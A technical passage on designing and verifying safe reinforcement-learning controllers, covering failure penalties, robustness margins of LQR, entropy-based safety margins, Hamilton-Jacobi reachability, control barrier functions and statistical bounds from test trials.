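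For example, let Ψ* be 100, Ψ̄ be 80, the budget be 10 and α be 5%. The controller that never exceeds the budget scores at least 80 after penalties, so the optimal controller does too. The optimal controller scores at most 100 before penalties, so its expected penalty is at most 20. Each run over budget incurs a penalty of at least 10λ, which is 400 when λ = 40, so at most 20/400 = 5% of runs can exceed the budget.

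These values guarantee that the controller meets the requirement, but not that it earns the most reward the requirement allows. With slightly different penalties, Jiang and colleagues show that the optimal controller earns the most reward possible for its level of risk. But λ determines that level, and the designer can't choose the level freely because a penalty still selects only corners of the boundary.

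The argument also requires a controller that never exceeds the budget, and such a controller may not exist when the dynamics are random. A budget also does not help with a single crash, because the accumulated cost stays at zero until the run is over.

Tracking the budget can also take a lot of computation. In *The Weakest Link*, a small language model learns to reason from a larger one, and the cost of each step depends on how improbable it is under the larger model, so tracking the budget would mean running the larger model whenever the small one is in use. The paper avoids this because a language model already conditions on all the text so far, which determines how much of the budget is gone. It also limits the average cost of every opening stretch of the text, not just the whole. With a limit of 1 on the average over 100 steps, a single step can have a cost of 100 if the others have none.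 If the limit applies to every opening stretch, the fifth step can have a cost of at most 5. The paper proves that no single weight on the cost reproduces this requirement for all rewards and costs.

### Using the long-run average

A limit on discounted cost can allow serious problems late in a run, as the repeated choice to leave showed. An alternative is to limit the average cost per step over an infinite run, which gives all times equal weight.

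Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do this for a learner that doesn't know the dynamics. They add the accumulated violation z to the state and change the reward for each step from r to

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the violation after the step. Φ is zero while the system is within its limit, then grows quadratically and finally linearly, which keeps the penalty for any one step bounded. When the learner adds up these rewards, all the intermediate Φ terms cancel, leaving the original total minus Φ for the final violation. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the lost reward and the accumulated violation both grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many steps therefore reduces the bound on the average violation about tenfold.

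Their proof assumes that the system can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every controller. An irreversible crash breaks this assumption. The result therefore suits limits on quantities such as delay or energy use, where the system can make up for earlier violations.

*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) uses the long-run average reward when failure is irreversible. Each step in a permitted state earns 1, and every step after a failure earns 0. A run averages 1 if it never fails and 0 if it does, however late the failure comes. The best expected average from a state therefore equals the highest achievable probability of never failing. In the earlier comparison, the controller that fails at step 20 scores 0 and the one with a 20% chance of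 early failure scores 0.8, so the safer controller correctly ranks higher.

For a finite model with known probabilities, a linear program gives the highest probability of never failing for all states at once, without a penalty or discount factor. The method leaves out the task reward, but a designer can add it afterwards by keeping only the actions that preserve this probability and maximising the reward among those.

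This works only if long-term survival is possible. Suppose strong gusts give every step at least a 0.1% chance of failure, whatever the controller does. The chance of surviving 10,000 steps is then at most 0.005%, and the chance of never failing is zero. Every controller scores 0, so the designer has to set a finite operating time or find a realistic limit on how strong the gusts can be.

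## Leaving a margin for disturbances

A controller that is safe in its model can fail on the real system because of a small error. In the earlier system, dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, a reward of x per second and failure at |x| = 2. When the discount time is 2 s or more, the reward alone keeps the optimal controller safe. But that controller drives the state to x = 1, the edge of the viability kernel, and needs the full u = −1 to hold it there. If the actuator delivers −0.99 instead of −1, the state drifts outwards and reaches 2 after 4.6 s.

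Optimal controllers go to the edge whenever the reward increases towards it. A larger failure penalty doesn't move them back, because in the model they never fail. A designer who knows the probability of each disturbance can add it to the model, as with the icy road. Disturbances whose probabilities she doesn't know are harder to prepare for.

### The cliff walk

The *cliff walk* is a standard textbook example in reinforcement learning. On a grid of four rows and twelve columns, an agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a route one row higher takes 15.

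Suppose one move in ten goes in a random direction, so 2.5% of moves go down by accident. On the edge route, the agent has about a 22% chance of falling as it passes the ten cliff cells. On the higher route, it falls only if it slips down twice in quick succession, which happens in about 0.6% of runs if it tries to step back up after the first slip. Without slips, neither route has any risk, so the optimal controller takes the shorter one whether the penalty for a fall is 100 or a million.

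The learning algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa end up on different routes when both make one move in ten at random to explore. Q-learning values each action as if the best-looking action will follow it, so it learns the edge route, and its random moves sometimes take it over the edge. Sarsa values each action by what actually follows, including random moves, so it learns a longer route farther from the edge and collects more reward during training. But if the designer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, both algorithms converge to the edge route.

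### The margins of the linear-quadratic regulator

Some optimal controllers have a margin that their design did not require. The best-known example is the linear-quadratic regulator in continuous time without discounting. Its *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the actuator's strength can differ from the model without making the system unstable. Its *phase margin* is the largest shift in timing that it tolerates, expressed as an angle. For a signal that repeats once a second, 60° is a delay of a sixth of a second.

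A system with one state shows where the gain margin comes from. Let dx/dt = ax + u with a > 0, and let the cost per second be qx² + u² with q > 0. The optimal controller is u = −Px, where

P = a + √(a² + q)

If the actuator multiplies every command by m, then dx/dt = (a − mP)x, which is stable when m > a/P. Since P is always larger than 2a, the optimal gain is more than twice the minimum needed for stability, and the system stays stable for every m from 1/2 upward.

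For larger systems, engineers cut the loop at the actuator, feed in a sine wave and measure what comes back. The result at each frequency, with its sign reversed, is a complex number g, whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the shift in timing. The system is on the verge of instability when g equals −1 at some frequency. Kalman showed that, for a regulator with one actuator, g always stays at least a distance of 1 from −1. Both margins follow from this:

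- On the real axis, g cannot lie between −2 and 0, so multiplying it by a factor above 1/2 cannot move it to −1.
- When g has size 1, the points 0, −1 and g form a triangle whose angle at 0 is at least 60°, so a rotation of less than 60° cannot move g to −1.

*Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended these results to systems with several actuators. According to *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980), the margins then hold for all the actuators at once, provided that either their strengths or their timings change, but not both. The controller also has to measure the whole state, and the cost has to penalise each actuator separately. If the cost includes products of different actuators' commands, the margins can be arbitrarily small.

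*Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) proved the same margins for nonlinear systems. The proof assumes that the control enters the dynamics linearly, that its cost is quadratic and that the controller measures every state exactly. A cost steeper than quadratic reduces the margin. With a cost of u⁴, for example, the paper's condition guarantees stability only if the actuator keeps at least three-quarters of its strength.

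Even the full margin does not cover an actuator that stops responding. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention a design study for the Trident submarine's automatic depth control, in which the system became unstable when one of its two actuators reached its limit. An actuator at its limit no longer responds to larger commands, so its effective strength can fall below one half.

Discounting and discrete time steps also weaken the guarantee. With γ = 0.95, the earlier one-number regulator is stable only if the actuator has between 0.58 and 6.4 times its modelled strength. With γ = 0.5, it is unstable even when the actuator matches the model. These margins only concern stability, so a system within them can still pass through the failure set.

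### When the controller has to estimate the state

Most controllers cannot measure the whole state. The standard solution for linear systems is a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state by combining noisy measurements with the model's predictions. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, using this estimate in the linear-quadratic regulator gives the lowest achievable average cost. But a counterexample from 1978 proved that the combination has no guaranteed margins.

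The counterexample has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The disturbance w has intensity σ, and the cost per second is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². If the actuator is m times as strong as the filter assumes, the system is unstable whenever

m > 1 + 1/[(2 + √(4 + q))(2 + √(4 + σ))]

| q and σ | Stable strengths with the whole state measured | Unstable with the filter above |
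|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 1.056 |
| 100 | above 0.16 | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | above 0.02 | 1.0001 |

With q and σ at 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% too strong or about 8% too weak. Raising q lets the regulator tolerate larger actuator errors when it measures the whole state, but only smaller ones when it uses the filter.

The filter causes the problem because it predicts the effect of each command from the modelled strength of the actuator. If the modelled strength is wrong, the controller reacts to a state that the system is not in. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the original margins return if the filter's model changes along with the real system, but the designer would have to know the error in advance. The counterexample doesn't show that every design with a filter is fragile, but it does mean that engineers have to test the margins of each one.

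### Planning for the worst disturbance

A designer who wants a guaranteed margin can start from a bound on the disturbance w. The next state is then f(x, a, w), where w can take any value within the bound. The *worst-case safe set* replaces the viability kernel and contains the states from which some controller avoids failure forever under every allowed sequence of disturbances. The earlier step-by-step construction still applies, except that a state now stays in the set only if it has an action that leads back into the set for every allowed w.

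In the cliff walk, suppose that a gust can replace any move with a step down, but never twice in a row. The cells along the edge are now unsafe, because one gust can push the agent off. One row higher, the agent can always step back up after a gust, so it takes the 15-step route. If gusts can come at every step, three in a row push the agent off even from the top row. Only the columns at the two ends are then safe, and the agent can never cross from one to the other. The worst-case controller stays at the start forever, even if gusts are rare in practice.

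The safe set can also be empty. In the system dx/dt = x + u + w, where the disturbance w lies between −d and d, the safe set shrinks from |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 1 − d. Keeping this margin reduces the reward by about d per second. If d is above 1, a steady outward push of size d is stronger than any control, so no state is safe. With d = 1.1, the system can fail about three seconds after starting at x = 0.

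If the set is empty, failure is unavoidable from every state. Every controller then counts as safe, because a controller is safe if it never fails from a state where failure is avoidable. The worst-case discounted risk still ranks controllers, but only by how long they can delay failure. In this case the designer has to change the problem by installing a stronger actuator, limiting the operating time, finding evidence for a smaller disturbance bound, or accepting some risk and estimating its probability.

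In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues note that classical worst-case methods mostly work by *constraint tightening*, keeping the system further inside its limits than the task requires. In reinforcement learning, the usual approach is to train the controller against an adversary that chooses the disturbances, which requires a specialised algorithm and a second learner. The paper proposes a simpler way to obtain a margin.

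### Rewarding a choice of safe actions

Their method uses the entropy bonus that algorithms such as soft actor-critic already include to encourage exploration. A random controller π chooses action a in state x with probability π(a | x), and its entropy there is

H(x) = −(sum over actions a of π(a | x) ln π(a | x))

This is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses equally among n actions. Adding up the entropy along a run gives S = H(x₀) + γH(x₁) + γ²H(x₂) + …, and the constrained problem becomes

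maximise E[G] + αE[S] over safe controllers

The designer sets α, called the *temperature*.

A safe controller can choose only among safe actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. On a grid with four moves, that limit is ln 4 = 1.39 in open space and ln 3 = 1.10 beside a cliff. The cliff also lowers entropy in cells farther away. Two cells from the cliff, all four moves are safe, but one leads to a cell from which the controller can obtain less entropy. The controller takes that move less often, so its entropy is below ln 4.

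For example, suppose a robot can settle in one of two places. At the edge it gets a reward of 1 per step and has two safe actions, while further inside it gets no reward and has four. Every safe action keeps the robot where it is. The edge is then worth 1 + α ln 2 per step and the interior is worth α ln 4, so the robot prefers the interior when α is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

Counting the safe actions in each state would not work as well. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a state scores higher because it has an extra safe action, although that action leads to a state with few options left. Their measure uses the entropy of the controller's own choices, so the extra action can raise the score only if the controller sometimes takes it, and then having few options afterwards counts against the score.

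They prove that a higher temperature never lowers the total entropy S of the optimal safe controller. The proof compares the optimal controllers for two temperatures, α and a larger β. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own temperature:

G_α + αS_α ≥ G_β + αS_β

G_β + βS_β ≥ G_α + βS_α

Adding the two lines gives (β − α)(S_β − S_α) ≥ 0, so S_β is at least S_α. The first line then implies that G_β is at most G_α, so a higher temperature never raises the return.

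They argue that a controller with many safe actions ahead is less likely to be pushed into an unsafe one. The evidence for this comes from experiments, and they do not prove that more entropy means fewer failures under disturbance.

### Penalties with an entropy bonus

The constrained problem requires knowing which actions are safe, so in practice the designer again replaces the constraint with a failure penalty p. With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty makes the random controller exactly safe, because every action keeps a positive probability. Massiani and colleagues prove that the probability of any unsafe action in a viable state is at most

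exp[ (c₁ + c₂α − c₃p)/α ]

for constants that depend on the system and the rewards, where c₃ is positive. A large enough penalty makes this as small as the designer likes.

The bound also explains why the most likely action becomes safe at a finite penalty. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so once the bound is below 1/n for every unsafe action, the most likely action must be safe.

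The earlier two-state example shows how much the two controllers can differ. Leaving earns 1 and leads to failure, and γ = 0.1. With α = 1 and p = 20, staying is the most likely action, so a controller that always takes the most likely action never fails. But the random controller leaves with a probability of about 26% at every step. Raising p to 100 reduces this probability to 0.012%.

The penalty also has to keep up with the temperature. In the same example, the penalty above which staying is the most likely action depends on what happens after failure:

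| After failure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| the run ends | 10 − 0.77α |
| the run continues with two actions | 10 |
| the run continues with four actions | 10 + 0.77α |

In the last case, the controller has more choice after failing than while staying safe, and it can collect entropy from that choice forever. A penalty of 20 is too small once α exceeds about 13. Ending the run at failure removes the incentive to fail, because the controller loses all future entropy.

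### Experiments with added noise

Massiani and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with a cliff of three cells in the middle of the bottom row and the target along the right-hand side. They computed the optimal controllers numerically, so learning errors did not affect the results. When a fence blocked moves into the cliff, raising the temperature made the most likely path run further from the edge and take longer. When they maximised entropy alone, the most likely path from the left led to the top left corner instead of the target. Without the fence, an agent that fell stayed in the cliff but could still choose among all four moves there. A large enough penalty reproduced the fenced behaviour, but any fixed penalty became too small once the temperature was high enough.

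They then trained controllers with soft actor-critic on two simulated systems, without noise. During testing, they used only each controller's most likely action and added random noise to it. For each temperature, they trained 25 controllers and tested each one for 100 runs.

The first system is a pendulum that starts upright. The reward is highest at a lean of 40°, and leaning to 90° counts as a failure with a penalty of 90. The motor is too weak to hold a 40° lean. With the standard simulator's settings, full torque balances gravity at about 24°, so a controller seeking reward moves towards the edge of the viability kernel. The second system is Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. The paper gives Hopper's failure penalty as 500 in the text but 300 in the table of settings.

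| System and maximum noise | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 0.8 | 45% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, 1.6 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Pendulum, 2 | 0% | 42% | 66% | 61% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 95% | 83% |
| Hopper, 1 | 0% | 14% | 34% | 48% |

Each entry is the average share of runs without a failure. Controllers with higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood far more noise. A noise of 2 is as large as the motor's full torque, so in the worst case no lean is safe. The controllers trained at α = 0.9 still survived two-thirds of the 200-step runs, because random noise rarely pushes the same way for long. An entropy bonus can therefore help where a worst-case design cannot, but it gives no guarantee against a steady push.

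The Hopper results are weaker evidence because they vary widely between training runs, and tolerance doesn't always rise with temperature. At a noise of 0.5, the success rate is 67% for α = 0.4 but 54% for α = 0.5. At α = 1, 11% of runs fail even without noise. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation to training runs that found poor solutions. Both systems also have continuous states and actions, while the theorems cover only finite, deterministic systems.

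The noise in these tests affects only the actions, and the controllers still receive exact readings of the state. As the Kalman filter example shows, a controller that tolerates errors in its actions when it has exact readings may tolerate only very small ones when it has to estimate the state.

### What the margin costs

In both systems the return fell as the temperature rose. The pendulum leaned less towards its target, and Hopper learned a slower gait. At high temperatures, some Hopper controllers stopped hopping and stood still, collecting only the reward for staying upright. Since the success rate counts only failures, a controller that stands still can score 100%. A designer who uses the success rate to choose the temperature should also check that the robot still does its task.

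When the margin matters, Massiani and colleagues also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature α towards zero during training. As α approaches zero, the optimal controller returns to the one with the highest reward, which may be at the edge. Sarsa likewise loses its safer route when its random moves stop.

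## Verifying that a controller is safe

Once a designer has settled the reward, the penalty and the margin, she still has to check the controller that results. There are four main checks, listed here from the strongest conclusion to the weakest:

| Check | What it needs | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a safe value function | the exact value function and a large enough penalty | exactly which states are viable |
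| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | a model and a bound on any disturbance | from which states some controller avoids failure, whatever the disturbance |
| Control barrier function | a one-step condition that holds throughout a set of states | that some controller can stay in that set forever |
| Trials | independent runs under operating conditions | an upper bound on the failure rate, at a chosen confidence |

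Only trials test a particular controller. The other checks identify a set of states from which safe control is possible, but a controller can still fail from those states. In the earlier two-state example with a penalty of 5, a threshold of 0 separates the two states correctly, yet the optimal controller fails. To verify a controller, the engineer also has to check that the action it takes in each state of the set keeps the system inside the set.

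### Reading the viability kernel off the value function

When the zeroth-order condition holds, every unviable state is worth less than every viable one. Massiani and colleagues use this gap to recover the kernel from the value function alone:

viability kernel = all states x with V_p(x) ≥ α

The threshold α must be greater than the left side of the condition and no greater than the right side. This formula was stated for continuous time, but it also works in discrete time if the two sides come from the discrete-time condition, because the Bellman equation then keeps the values of unviable states at or below the left side and the values of viable states at or above the right side.

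The engineer can choose α without knowing the kernel. If the lowest possible reward is r_min, a safe controller's return is always at least r_min/(1 − γ), so α can be set to this bound once the penalty is large enough to bring the left side of the condition below it. When no reward is negative, α = 0 works for the same reason.

Using a value threshold to separate states where a crash is avoidable from those where it isn't can require a larger penalty than making the controller safe. With a penalty of 20, the car that starts 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s stops in time. But at 30 m and 20 m/s, where a crash is unavoidable, the state has a value of 29 − 0.81 × 20 = 12.8, while a parked car has a value of 0. Because the parked car is safe but has the lower value, no threshold can classify both states correctly until the penalty exceeds about 36.

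When rewards inside the kernel are negative, a threshold of zero is too high. For the satellite that loses points for thrust and speed, the valid thresholds lie between −4.54 and −4.53 at a penalty of 136. A threshold of zero would keep only the states from which the satellite can stay safe forever without thrusting or moving fast. The lowest reward inside the kernel is −2 and γ is 0.6, so r_min/(1 − γ) is −5. Based on the figures for this satellite, raising the penalty to about 225 would make −5 a valid threshold.

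If the threshold is too high, every selected state is viable, but the system may be unable to stay in the selected set. Suppose the car's penalty is 200, so that a threshold of zero recovers the kernel, but the engineer uses a threshold of 10. The car can only hold its speed or brake, so it eventually stops or crashes. It leaves the set in both cases, because a stopped car has a value of 0, which is below the threshold.

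The simplest way to recover the kernel is to train a separate value function with no task reward. Any positive penalty then works, and the threshold is zero. Raising the satellite's penalty from 1 to 1,000 widens the gap below zero from 0.0054 to 5.4, but the values grow in proportion, so a learner still needs the same relative accuracy.

When the dynamics are random, the corresponding threshold is on the probability of failure. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, define the safe set as the states from which the lowest achievable probability of failure is at most a chosen tolerance. They compute that lowest probability as the value of a control problem in which only the first failure counts.

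### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* leaves out the task reward and scores each trajectory by its worst moment. It starts from a margin h(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the largest worst-case margin that any controller can achieve from there:

V(x) = max over controllers of [ min over t of h(xₜ) ]

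*CrossSafe* (2026) gives the corresponding Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }

For the car, let h be the distance to the wall, counted as negative past the wall. V is then the current distance minus the stopping distance, speed²/10. At 20 m/s, V is 10 when the car is 50 m from the wall and −10 when it is 30 m away. The boundary V = 0 is the same parabola as before, and the engineer found it without setting a penalty.

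Because V is a minimum, not a discounted sum, a failure counts the same however late it comes. This helps with the system dx/dt = x + u, where no finite penalty was enough when the discount time was short. With the margin 2 − |x|, every state in the kernel has a value of at least 1, and every state outside it at most 0.

Reachability can also account for disturbances by using the worst one at each step. This gives the worst-case safe set described earlier, which tends to be very conservative.

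#### Discounting the margin

The equation above is hard to learn from data because it can have many solutions. For a car parked 5 m from the wall, it reduces to V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. A learner that starts with a wrong value can therefore keep it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, addressed this with a discounted version:

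V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, each update of this equation is a contraction, meaning it brings any two estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. That solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

At any lower γ, the answer can be wrong in the dangerous direction, because a large margin now can outweigh a crash later. For the car at 20 m/s, the discounted value becomes positive at these distances:

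| γ | Distance at which the car appears safe |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26.9 m |
| 0.9 | 33.0 m |
| 0.99 | 39.3 m |
| 0.999 | 39.9 m |
| no discounting | 40 m |

At γ = 0.9, a car 35 m from the wall has a positive value even though it cannot stop. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for changing the meaning of the reachable set in this way. It proposes a discounted equation that keeps the zero boundary in the same place as without discounting, and its numerical results agree closely with the standard solutions.

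#### The cost of high dimensions

The classical method divides the state space into a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used this method in practice on systems with at most six state variables.

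Neural networks extend the method to many more dimensions. Ganai and colleagues list a learned version that works with 112, most of them from a laser scanner. But a learned value function only approximates the solution, and Ganai and colleagues say that checking whether the approximation preserves the guarantee is an open challenge. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by treating the learned controller as untrusted and putting a supervisor over it. They also check it with extensive random simulation.

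### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* can prove that a set is safe without an exact value function. In discrete time, it is a function h that satisfies two conditions for some α between 0 and 1, where α is now a rate and no longer a threshold:

- h(x) is negative in every failure state.
- From every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some action leads to a state where h is at least (1 − α)h(x).

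The second condition covers only one step, but the next state also has h ≥ 0, so the condition applies again there and a controller can stay in the set forever. With α = 0.1, h may fall by at most a tenth of its value per step. With α = 1, the next state only has to remain in the set, which is enough for safety.

For the car, h = distance − speed²/10 − 1 is a barrier function. Braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so h stays constant. The set where h ≥ 0 leaves out safe states from which the car would stop less than a metre from the wall. Because a barrier function may leave out safe states, it is easier to find than the whole kernel.

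Massiani and colleagues prove that a safe value function minus a valid threshold is a barrier function of the kernel in continuous time, provided that:

- the zeroth-order condition holds
- the kernel is closed and bounded
- the value function is continuously differentiable on the kernel
- its slope is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

The last requirement excludes the value function trained with no task reward. This function recovers the kernel, but it is zero everywhere inside the kernel, so it can't be used to detect when the system is approaching the edge.

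In the other direction, *Inverse-Optimal Safety Control for Hybrid Systems* (Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice, 2025) proves that every control barrier function in its setting is the value function of a game between the controller and a disturbance. The construction starts from the barrier function and derives the game's cost from it, so the result doesn't show that an engineer's existing task reward is safe.

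#### Checking a learned value function

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) tests whether value functions learned by ordinary reinforcement learning satisfy these conditions. The reward is 1 per step and 0 for entering a failure state, which ends the run. With γ = 0.99, a safe state has a value of 100. If every unviable state leads to failure within ten steps, its value is at most about 9.6. The paper therefore uses h = V − R, with a threshold R between those two values. A threshold of zero would not work because failure carries no penalty, so no state has a negative value.

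They also prove that h remains a barrier function if the learned values are close enough to the exact ones. They call the permitted error very large and give 47 as an example, but their own condition limits it to about 45. With the settings used in their experiments, R = 50 and α = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of only about 2.6. With α = 1, it allows about 40.

The experiments use CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. They measure *validity*, the share of sampled states in which the barrier conditions hold, and *coverage*, the share that h marks as safe. Both measures matter because a function that marks no state as safe has perfect validity but is useless.

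| Network | Return (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 493 | 48% | 77% |
| output limited to the possible range of values | 500 | 75% | 48% |

The plain network earned almost the maximum return, although the barrier conditions failed in about half the sampled states. A controller that balances the pole well stays near the middle, so its return depends little on the values in other states. The usual measure of learning error, which compares each value with the next reward and the next value, also did not distinguish good barrier functions from bad ones.

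Validity rose to about 100% when Tan and colleagues both limited the network's output and trained it to give failure states a value of zero. When they used the learned function to override random actions that it rated as unsafe, even the best version did not prevent every failure. They attribute this to sampling, since a check of many states can miss the few where the condition fails. A proof would also have to cover the states between the samples, for example by using a known limit on how quickly h and the dynamics can change. They acknowledge that no such proof is possible if the dynamics are a complete black box.

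### Joining the reward and the safety margin

The methods so far learn safety separately from the task or rely on a penalty to combine them. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward and the margin into a single equation. Without disturbances or randomness, it is

Q(x, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, h } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(x′, a′), S(x, a) }

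Here x′ is the next state, and S is the discounted worst margin of the controller that the learner currently ranks highest. S limits how much future reward can raise the value of an action. If an action leads to failure and S is sufficiently negative, no amount of later reward can give that action a high value. The learner updates S faster than Q so that S stays current as the highest-ranked controller changes.

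The limit must not affect safe actions, or the controller would give up reward unnecessarily. The engineer therefore multiplies the margin by a large number K. A sufficient value is

K = (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)δ)

where R_max is the highest reward and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that a safe controller can have in any viable state. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010. If δ is zero, no finite K guarantees the best safe return, though under a further condition the loss disappears as K grows. K has much the same role as a failure penalty, and it too becomes enormous when the gap between safe and unsafe states is small.

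The proof covers finite models and assumes that learning gets close enough to a safe solution. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds with a neural network. They compared a neural version of their joint method with a *safety filter*, which overrides unsafe actions, on eleven simulated tasks. Average failure cost rounded to 0.00 for both methods in seven tasks, and the joint method earned more reward in ten of the eleven. These results are good evidence that combining the objectives can improve performance, but weaker evidence that the controllers are safe.

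### Testing by trials

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of runs. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the engineer can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A controller that fails in 0.1% of runs would still pass this test about one time in twenty. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%. The bound applies to a single run. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 63%.

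In the tests by Rao and colleagues, the bound on the failure rate depends on what counts as a run. They trained five controllers for each task and ran each one 300 times, for 1,500 runs. If all the runs were clean, the bound would be 0.2% for a controller picked at random from the five, but 1% for any particular one. The training method itself has only five independent results, and even five safe controllers would be compatible with a method that produces an unsafe one 45% of the time. A reported cost of 0.00 also doesn't establish that all the runs were clean. If each failure has a cost of 1, the average over 1,500 runs would round to 0.00 with as many as seven failures.

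#### When the bound does not apply

**The starting states change.** The shelf robot with a penalty of 4 passes every test that starts far enough from the near edge, but fails in 32% of runs when it starts at a random point on the shelf. An engineer can allow for a limited change, because if no start is more than five times as common in operation as in testing, the failure rate is at most five times as high.

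**Disturbances are rare or missing.** Suppose a strong gust occurs in one run in 10,000 and always causes a crash. The chance that 3,000 test runs contain no such gust is 74%. The bound of 0.1% is still correct as an average over all runs, but on a stormy day the controller fails every time. If the simulator has no gusts, even the average is wrong. Testing with a gust in every run is better. If a controller completes 300 such runs without crashing, at most 1% of gusts cause a crash, which adds no more than one failure per million ordinary runs. This last figure depends on knowing how often gusts occur.

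**The runs are not independent.** Running a deterministic simulator 3,000 times from the same start amounts to one test. A thousand runs on one calm afternoon provide little information about how the controller behaves in other weather.

**The engineer reuses the tests for tuning.** Suppose she tests 20 controllers on 3,000 new runs each, and each controller fails in 0.1% of runs. The chance that at least one passes without a failure is 64%, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety when she has picked that controller from the 20. Allowing for all 20 attempts doubles the bound on the failure rate to about 6/n. Changing the controller after each failure and repeating the same tests is worse, because the changes can fit those particular runs. The final test should use new runs that did not influence the design.

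### Symptoms and likely causes

When a check fails, the pattern of failures often narrows down the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only from starts near the edge of the kernel | The penalty is slightly too small, or the learner has little data there. Huh and Yang note that safe controllers tend to avoid the border, which makes learned safety estimates less accurate there. | Start more training and test runs near the edge, then raise the penalty |
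| Failures only late in an episode | The discount time is short compared with the time to failure, or training episodes end too early | Penalise an earlier warning sign, raise γ or lengthen the episodes |
| The controller fails quickly and on purpose | Staying alive costs more than failing | Remove negative rewards for safe states |
| No failures, but the task remains undone | The entropy bonus is too large, or the learner never found the task reward | Compare the return with that of a simple safe controller |
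| Safe in simulation, unsafe on the real system | The controller operates at the edge of the kernel and has no margin for model error | Test with weaker actuators and noisier measurements |
| The recovered safe set is empty or very small | The threshold is too high, often because some rewards are negative | Use r_min/(1 − γ) and a larger penalty |
| The recovered safe set contains states that lead to failure | The penalty is too small, or discounting has shifted the reachability boundary | Raise the penalty or γ, then compare with simulated emergency manoeuvres |
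| High return, but the value function is a poor guide to safety | The learner has seen only the states that a good controller visits | Train from more varied starts and measure validity and coverage |
| The penalty needed keeps rising as the grid gets finer | The time to failure has no upper bound | Add a margin inside the kernel or revise the model near the edge |

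## What changes when the controller is trained

Any penalty above the threshold is guaranteed to make the controller safe if the controller uses the exact value function. For systems with more than a few state variables, engineers usually train a neural network to estimate the values, and the controller takes whichever action the network ranks highest. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still makes the trained controller safe.

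### Two steps of the argument that fail

The proof relies on the Bellman equation, which a network satisfies only approximately. If the two sides of the equation differ by at most δ in every state, the values can be wrong by as much as δ/(1 − γ), because an error in the next state's value carries over into the current one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 10.

The argument also holds only if the penalty lowers the values of unviable states without changing those of viable ones. A network computes all its values from the same weights, so a training step that lowers one state's value also shifts the values of similar states.

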